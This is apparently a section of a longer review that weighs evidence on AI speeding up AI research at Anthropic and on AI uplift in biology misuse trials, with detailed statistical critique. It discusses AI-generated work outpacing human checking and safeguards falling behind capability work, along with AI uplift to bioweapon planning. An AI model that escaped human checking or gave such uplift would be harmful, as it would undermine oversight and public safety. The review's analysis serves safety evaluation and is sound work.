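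How far the value rises depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. In a July study of researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) uses this formula:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the gain in a researcher's output, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is how much faster AI makes the coding. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If σ is 0, extra code is useless without more of everything else. For the engineer, with β = 0.5 and g = 5, U is then 1.7. It approaches 2.2 as σ approaches 1 and reaches 3 if σ is 2. METR does not know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tests a range.

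People's own estimates also depend on whether they are judging the value of their work or its speed. METR (2026) surveyed technology workers about each separately. According to a summary by clawdbytes (2026), the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 in March 2026, and its speed by a factor of 3. If respondents overestimated their speed as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the real speed-up would be a factor of about 2. Nobody has tested whether that error still applies. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of its own staff was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

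Measures of output can exaggerate productivity gains even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be just as happy without any AI assistance if its technical staff could do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, at four times their normal speed. The author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

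Even a real gain in the value of researchers' work may not speed up research by the same factor. Suppose researchers spend four weeks of a ten-week project working and six waiting for experiments to run. If AI doubles the researchers' speed, the project still takes eight weeks, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Better ideas could increase the speed-up by reducing the number of experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists limited computing power among the factors that could hold back progress in this way.

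### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions of METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

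METR had no identical company working without AI to use as a control group, so it compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's earlier progress. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR compared how fast the best scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. From all its evidence, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

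When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models, and all of them test well-specified tasks.

METR's figure is for the total change in the rate of progress, which has causes besides AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, other changes alone would have brought it to 1.2 times the old rate, so the speed-up from AI would be 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration.

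Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

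### A jump or a faster trend

Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview, but the company might have made one unusually large advance and then continued at its earlier pace. To test this, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts. A jump alone did not fit the data, as METR had also found, but a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fitted quite well.

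On dprkay's reading of the chart, scores were now rising by about 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's estimate of 1.9 gives an old rate of about 15 points a year. The table compares three simplified paths that reach the same score after one year.

| Path | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 29 points a year | 29 | 58 |
| One jump of 14 points, then 15 points a year | 29 | 44 |
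| One jump of 4.5 points, then 24.5 points a year | 29 | 53.5 |

All three justify saying that Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Their predictions for the next year differ, depending on whether the faster pace continues.

Scores from between the start and end of the year can help distinguish these paths, and METR had such data on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single step, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. But dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and scores within two points of them, and infers that they are versions of the same models. If so, they add less independent evidence than separate models would. Overall, dprkay's view is close to METR's: progress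 is now about twice as fast as before, but was nearer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

Another possibility is that the trend did become steeper, but for reasons other than AI assistance. In a later entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another running series on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, possibly because it benefited from the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes an industry-wide acceleration to reasoning models.

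METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. According to dprkay, METR's report quotes an Anthropic researcher who favors an explanation other than AI, but a redaction hides that explanation. Future scores could help settle the question. If a new training method caused the change, progress should continue at about the new rate until the method stops producing gains. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should speed up further as the models improve, unless something such as a shortage of computing power holds it back.

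### Why the speed of research matters to safety rules

Companies use other tests to decide whether a model has dangerous abilities. Faster research leaves less time between those tests and the next, more capable model. If progress doubles in speed, as much progress will happen during a six-month safety review as used to happen in a year. Chan and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could arrive before the defences against them. AI may also produce code and experiments faster than people can check them, so errors could go unnoticed in the systems that train the next model.

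Some safety frameworks therefore treat a speed-up in research as itself a danger sign. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but Benzinga (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe it was working twice as fast as it would without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that put the central estimate of the speed-up at just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures.

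These measurements are too uncertain to distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one slightly above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A single figure for the whole company also does not show whether safety research is keeping up. If AI made work on new abilities 2 times as fast but work on safeguards only 1.2 times as fast, safeguards would fall further behind even though both had sped up. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies measure the two separately. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between them, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

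## Biology questions and written plans with and without AI

Trials of AI in biology usually measure how much AI improves people's answers, rather than how much time it saves them. Researchers run these trials mainly to find out whether AI could help people without expert training misuse biology. In some trials, participants answer questions with known answers, and in others they write a plan that experts grade. Participants do all the work on a computer, so the trials don't test what they could do in a laboratory.

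Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight question sets. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also did better than experts without it. Most of the researchers worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

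### What "four times as accurate" means

Ten of the 57 participants answered questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Most of the ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or psychology. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on the two coding sets. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 participants to one condition, and most of the 47 did a single task.

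Participants with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control group could search the web, but with Google's AI summaries turned off. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours per question on four of the sets to 13 hours for the longest task.

| Question set or task | Time limit | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
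|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which AI did not help. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to interpret it, which may have removed most of AI's advantage. On another ABC-Bench task, both groups scored zero, so the ratio is undefined.

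Across all the sets, AI raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5. The published figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, because Zhang and colleagues describe its 95% interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one for an odds ratio. At a control rate of 5%, that odds ratio converts to a risk ratio of about 3.6 (2.4 to 5.3). The uplift is still large, but it amounts to about one extra correct answer in every eight attempts.

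The same ten people gave all of the roughly 390 answers to the six non-coding sets. Alternating between conditions controls for differences in their ability, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Some of the 57 participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used AI better than most novices would.

The scoring rule made the ratio larger. In three of the sets, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if the participant selects every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has five statements, and AI raises a person's accuracy on each from 60% to 80%. The chance of getting the whole question right rises from 8% to 33%. The risk ratio is 1.3 for single statements and 4.2 for whole questions.

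Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections each participant would have had to change to reach the correct answer. Participants with AI needed fewer changes at every checkpoint, so the benefit does not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Such scoring may suit laboratory work, where one wrong step can ruin a procedure, but it makes the ratio a poor measure of how much more people knew.

### Experts with less time and models without people

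The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. The novices had up to 90 minutes on the same three sets.

| Question set | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% |

A novice with AI and an hour and a half can therefore outscore an expert who has at most half an hour and no AI. The comparison does not show who would score higher with equal time. Novices recorded their best guess every 30 minutes, so the researchers could compare the groups at the half-hour mark. On the pathogen test, novices with AI improved their scores during the session, so their lead over the experts would probably be smaller at that point.

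The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions, it scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices with AI. Novices could not have known in advance which model would do best, so the average model is a fairer comparison. On the pathogen test, the average model scored 41.1%, almost the same as novices with AI.

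Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with the models helped. But this part of the study used only 18 questions, and the researchers ended it early because a few participants had found questions from the exam online.

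Novices might therefore have scored higher with the same models if they had trusted the good ones more, and newer models are stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test on its own. If novices submitted its answers unchanged and the control group still scored 5.1%, the risk ratio would be about 11.

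Novices were also overconfident. When they were 100% confident in an answer, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those in the control group about 35% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' finding about safeguards is weaker than their abstract suggests. The abstract states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models. That figure comes from an automated analysis of written comments, which assumed that people who didn't mention difficulty had none. The percentage matches 69 out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once. It also found mentions of AI refusals among 22% of the control group, who were not using AI.

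### The first trials of written plans

A person who can answer separate questions correctly may still be unable to combine the answers into a workable plan. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published one of the first trials to grade whole plans, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Teams of three planned a hypothetical attack over seven weeks, with each person working up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts graded how feasible the plans were.

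The plans generally scored poorly, and the difference between teams with and without AI was not significant (p = 0.64). If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. But the main comparison had only about a dozen teams. A trial that compares four teams without AI to eight with it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises scores by about two standard deviations, which is a very large gain. RAND's result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now far out of date.

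OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants completed tasks covering five stages of a hypothetical process, and experts graded their accuracy out of 10.

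On average, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, because the gains were not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. Without that correction, the biologists' gain in total accuracy would have been significant. OpenAI also compared how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, the level it considered potentially worrying, and again found no significant difference.

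One improvement can lead to all of these readings. In an invented example, each group has 25 experts, those without AI average 5.5 points, AI adds 0.88 points, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Analysis | Result | p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, as the only test | 5.5 → 6.4, a ratio of 1.2 | 0.04 | Yes, below 0.05 |
| Mean score, as one of ten tests | 5.5 → 6.4, a ratio of 1.2 | 0.04 | No, the limit is 0.005 |
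| People scoring at least 8 | About 1 of 25 → 4 of 25, a ratio of 4 | 0.35 | No |

The pass mark of 8 produces the most alarming ratio but the weakest statistical evidence. It ignores improvements below that mark, such as a rise from 4 to 7, so the comparison depends on only a few people.

The Bonferroni correction in the second row divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests. Without it, ten independent tests with no real effects have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the correction also makes real effects easier to miss. In the example, it cuts the chance of detecting the improvement from about 50% to about 20%.

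The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to OpenAI's interpretation of its study and called the study "deeply worrisome" in a February 2024 issue of the newsletter *Marcus on AI*. His objection is reasonable in safety testing, where missing a real danger can do more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by naming total accuracy as its main outcome in advance and treating the other tests as secondary.

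### Anthropic's 2025 trial and the ceiling on the ratio

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, so it seems to exclude OpenAI's 2024 study. Anthropic described the trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the most accessible alternative to AI. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

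| Group | Mean score | Ratio to control | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 51% |

Under the thresholds Anthropic had set, a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk at an acceptable level, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. But a ratio of 5 was impossible because the control score was 25%, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4.

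Let c be the control group's mean score and t the AI group's, both as fractions of full marks. The ratio is t/c, which cannot exceed 1/c because t cannot exceed 1. If c = 0.25, the ratio is at most 4, even if every participant with AI writes a perfect plan.

| Control score | Highest possible ratio | AI-group score needed for 2.8 | AI-group score needed for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 50% |
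| 20% | 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | impossible |
| 34% | 2.9 | 95% | impossible |
| 40% | 2.5 | impossible | impossible |

The alternative mark was also impossible to meet in this trial if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores. The largest possible difference is 1 − c, which was 75 points here, and the mark requires 80. Both marks can be met only if the control score is 20% or less. If "raw uplift" instead means the AI group's own score, a score of 80% would have met the mark with a ratio of only 3.2.

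This ceiling can make a model look safer for reasons unrelated to the model. An easier rubric, better-qualified participants or more time could raise the control score to 40%, and then no model could reach the 2.8 mark, because even a perfect score would be only 2.5 times the control score. The last column of the results table avoids this problem by dividing the gain by the largest possible gain, (t − c)/(1 − c). By that measure, Opus 4 closed about half of the gap between the control group's score and a perfect score.

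Opus 4 came close to the 2.8 mark. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8, and a change of that size could easily occur by chance in groups this small. If the ± 13 points describes the spread of scores within each group of nine, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a 95% margin of error, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4.

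Anthropic decided that the ratio of 2.53 was too close to the mark to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, although every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. If passing had required a plan with no critical failures, the pass rate would have been zero in every group and no ratio could have been calculated.

The marks came from an analysis of real-world risk, where an untrained person's chance of success is presumably far below 25%, so a fivefold increase would be possible. Anthropic used similar marks for the written trial as a precaution, though it noted that such trials are much weaker stand-ins for the real world. A rubric score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of carrying out the plan, so a ratio of 2.53 between scores is weak evidence of the ratio between chances of success. In a later laboratory trial, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular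 biology?*, AI gave novices no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic also tested whether Claude helped people with PhD-level training to write a difficult virology protocol. Deloitte designed the rubric, which lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Before testing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two warning signs: a mean score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

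Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8%, 1.97 times the control score. The control group must therefore have scored about 34%, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only about 2.9. About one more percentage point for the AI group would have raised the ratio above 2.

The choice of control group mattered more than that point. Both groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, while those in the earlier Opus 4 trial had two, and the earlier control group scored about 27%. The Opus 4.5 group's score was 2.4 times that. Anthropic was right to use the control group that had the same four days, but the comparison shows that a longer deadline can lower the ratio by helping people without AI.

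In the next trial, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the limit from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. After consulting experts, it said the new limit better reflects the obstacles people face when they turn a complex protocol into physical work. The change affected the outcome of the Claude Mythos Preview trial two months later.

| Model used | Days allowed | Average critical failures (of 18) | Below 4.5? | Below 1.8? |
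|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | Yes | No |

Mythos Preview would have triggered the original warning but did not trigger the new one. A simple calculation supports Anthropic's reason for the change. If each of the 18 failures is independent and equally likely, an average of 4.5 failures means that only 0.6% of protocols have no failures, while an average of 1.8 means that 15% have none. The new limit is therefore closer to the point where some protocols might work. However, the original limit gave an earlier warning, and dropping it leaves a company less time to prepare for the next model.

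People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people with Opus 4.5, so the table does not show a steady improvement. The extra day may explain this, or it may be chance, since each group had only ten people. Anthropic states that everyone in the trials of these two models and Mythos Preview had 16 hours to work, so the extra day lengthened the study window but did not add working time. The Mythos Preview trial had 12 people with the model and only six in the control group.

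Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, without a person. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the 4.3 for people using the model. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the person added little to the model's performance, although five runs are too few to show whether the model did better alone or with a person.

In a separate trial with Opus 4.6, twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to propose new biological workflows, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that the result would be notable only if the difference in mean scores was significant and at least some participants fully succeeded. The AI group scored about twice as high, but graders judged no plan likely to succeed.

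### Ratings in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's later system cards rely less on ratios. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a chemistry trial in which seven people used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports a significant uplift over the control group but gives no ratio. With three people in the control group, a ratio would have been very imprecise.

The June card also describes an exercise in defending crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three general microbiologists and three plant disease specialists, each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled in using AI. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams. Because every team used AI, the exercise measured whether AI can replace specialist knowledge, not how much it improves a plan.

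Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. If 16 hours is two working days, the teams worked about 36 times as fast. Unlike a ratio of scores, this ratio of times isn't capped by a maximum score, but it depends on the graders' estimates because nobody did the work without AI.

In the September card, Anthropic reports its human tests mainly as expert ratings. Specialists rated the help they received from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

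Such ratings can show which kinds of help matter, and a high score in the control group doesn't limit them. But each expert must imagine what they would have achieved without the model, and METR's 2025 trial of programmers showed how badly people can misjudge this. In September's version of the crop exercise, seven of nine participants rated the task as impossible without the model. That belief could have been tested by having similar biologists attempt the task without AI for the same 16 hours.

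## The Active Site laboratory trial

People who answer biology questions better with AI may still fail at laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI had completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) also reports results under other success criteria, and the group with AI did better on most of them.

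### Design and scoring

The participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) in a fully equipped laboratory. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but they were not typical of the public. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological sciences, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

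The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to an internet-only group and 77 to a group with AI. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with the filters against dangerous requests turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended.

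Participants were given a goal for each task, but no instructions or training in the techniques. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants also did a warm-up task in measuring liquids and a separate task in measuring RNA.

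The scorers did not know which group a sample came from. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups. The researchers also wrote their analysis code before they learned who had been in which group.

After the trial but before unblinding, the researchers changed some scoring rules, including cutting the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original. They had given participants too little DNA for the original threshold to be reasonable, and they set the new one to match what their own staff could achieve. Because they were still blinded, they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group. But a lower threshold can only raise success rates, so both groups might have done worse on the core sequence under the original rule.

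### How the result depends on the success criterion

The researchers planned every comparison in this table before unblinding. All rates except those in the third row are for the full analysis set, which counts dropouts as failures.

| Success criterion | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
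| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, per-protocol set | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) | 0.025 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without AI and four with it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The AI group did better on two of the three core tasks but slightly worse on the whole sequence, because its successes were spread across more people. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus and 12 completed the cloning, but only four completed all three tasks. Without AI, nine produced the virus, 14 completed the cloning and five completed all three.

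The evidence that AI helped is strongest for cell culture, but whether the result is significant depends on which participants the analysis includes. The per-protocol set has 64 people in each group, nearly all of whom attended at least 35 sessions. It excludes 12 people without AI and 13 with it, and only two of those excluded from each group succeeded. Leaving out these mostly unsuccessful participants increases the difference in success rates from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points. Uneven dropout can bias a per-protocol comparison, but the two groups lost similar numbers of people.

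Two other choices made it easier to reach significance. The researchers used one-sided tests, which assess only whether AI helps. A two-sided test, which also assesses whether it harms, would double the per-protocol P-value to about 0.05. They also did not correct for testing four separate tasks, arguing that each involves a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would have required a P-value below 0.0125.

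In a planned exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues also report that the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average than the internet group (P = 0.02). The average covers 53 days and counts anyone who had not succeeded by then as taking all 53, so part of the difference comes from more people succeeding rather than from people succeeding faster. In the same data, half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45, a gap of two weeks.

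After unblinding, the researchers added a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

For the core sequence, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, even though fewer people completed it with AI than without. The model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so the many successes at cell culture influence the estimates for tasks with few successes. This makes sense if AI helps in much the same way throughout, but it would hide the difference if AI helped people grow cells and misled them about DNA. A version of the model that estimated each task's effect separately predicted the results almost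 as well, so the data give little reason to prefer the pooled version.

### Milestones and smaller steps

When few people finish a task, measuring partial progress can provide more information than counting completions. The researchers had registered a milestone for each task, an intermediate result that earned partial credit. A larger share of people with AI than without it reached the milestones for cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%). For virus production, the share was 13% in both groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

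In the virus production task, fourteen people with AI succeeded but only ten reached the milestone, which should have been easier. The two criteria measured different things, and the researchers had lowered only the success criterion. AI's apparent effect therefore depends on which criterion is used, with a risk ratio of 1.54 for success and 0.99 for the milestone.

The milestones also came late in each task, so someone who had nearly reached one got the same result as someone who had never started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps in an exploratory analysis. The AI group was ahead on 21, all except the last step of cloning. Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17 steps, and 17 is the number of steps in the three core tasks.

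Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a lead at the start tends to last. A model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Treating the steps as independent coin tosses would overstate the evidence, because a result at least this lopsided in AI's favour would then occur only about once in 180,000 trials.

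Some of the early steps require little skill, such as reporting that you have started or requesting any materials, right or wrong. In the cloning task, people with AI made their first request sooner but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without it. Confident but wrong advice could move someone quickly through the early steps. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually, but the trial was too short to test this.

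A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory used a simpler task and suggests a different way to measure steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports on employees with no laboratory experience who tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the rates do not show what participants could do alone.

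After a second attempt, four out of five in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives three out of five for the control group, but it also reports one success on each attempt, which adds up to two. The risk ratio after two attempts is therefore 1.3 or 2, compared with 3 after one.

The pilot's researchers recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. In Active Site's trial, someone who could not grow cells never got to try producing the virus, so the results for virus production partly reflect skill at cell culture. Independent segments would measure the two skills separately, though they would not show whether anyone could complete the whole sequence.

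They also argue that such studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much and laboratory outcomes are hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where participants get stuck and how they use AI. Such records can explain a result, but with too few participants, it is hard to tell whether AI or individual ability made the difference.

### Why the trial had too little power

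The researchers chose the number of participants based on assumed success rates for each task. Their assumptions were close for cell culture without AI but far too high for the other core tasks.

| Task | Assumed, internet only → with AI | Observed, internet only → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% → 58% | 55% → 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18% → 16% |
| Virus production | 42% → 63% | 12% → 18% |
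| All three | 18.8% → 40.4% | 6.6% → 5.2% |

They had expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, the reverse of what happened.

If the assumed rates had been correct, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the effect. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise to about 12%). A trial would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, or about 1,200 per group if the true risk ratio is 1.4, as the pooled model estimates.

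The trial is still strong evidence against the very large gain its planners expected. Four of 77 people succeeded, which puts the true success rate at no more than about 13% (at 95% confidence), compared with the 40% the planners had assumed.

Outside forecasters also expected too much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute before the results came out. The group included experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

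| Median forecast for the core sequence | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. But the virologists' median forecasts implied the smallest relative benefit from AI, and this was the closest to both the observed ratio and the pooled estimate. They overestimated novices' abilities more than the benefit of AI.

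Among the 65 people who answered a second survey, the result only slightly lowered the median probability given to a very large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. They expected a much smaller gain, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

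### Whether more time would have separated the groups

The AI group's lead on intermediate steps suggests that more of its members might have finished in a longer trial. In the cloning task, ten people with AI and four without reached the milestone but did not complete the task. If all of them had finished, the success rates would have been 29% with AI and 24% without, and the difference would still have been far from significant. More people would probably also have reached the milestone with more time, but extra time would not have helped those who kept following a mistaken plan.

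For cell culture, a longer trial might have narrowed the gap in success rates between the AI and internet groups. Part of AI's effect was to speed people up, and the internet group was still catching up when the trial ended. If everyone eventually succeeded, the gap would disappear, although AI would still have saved time.

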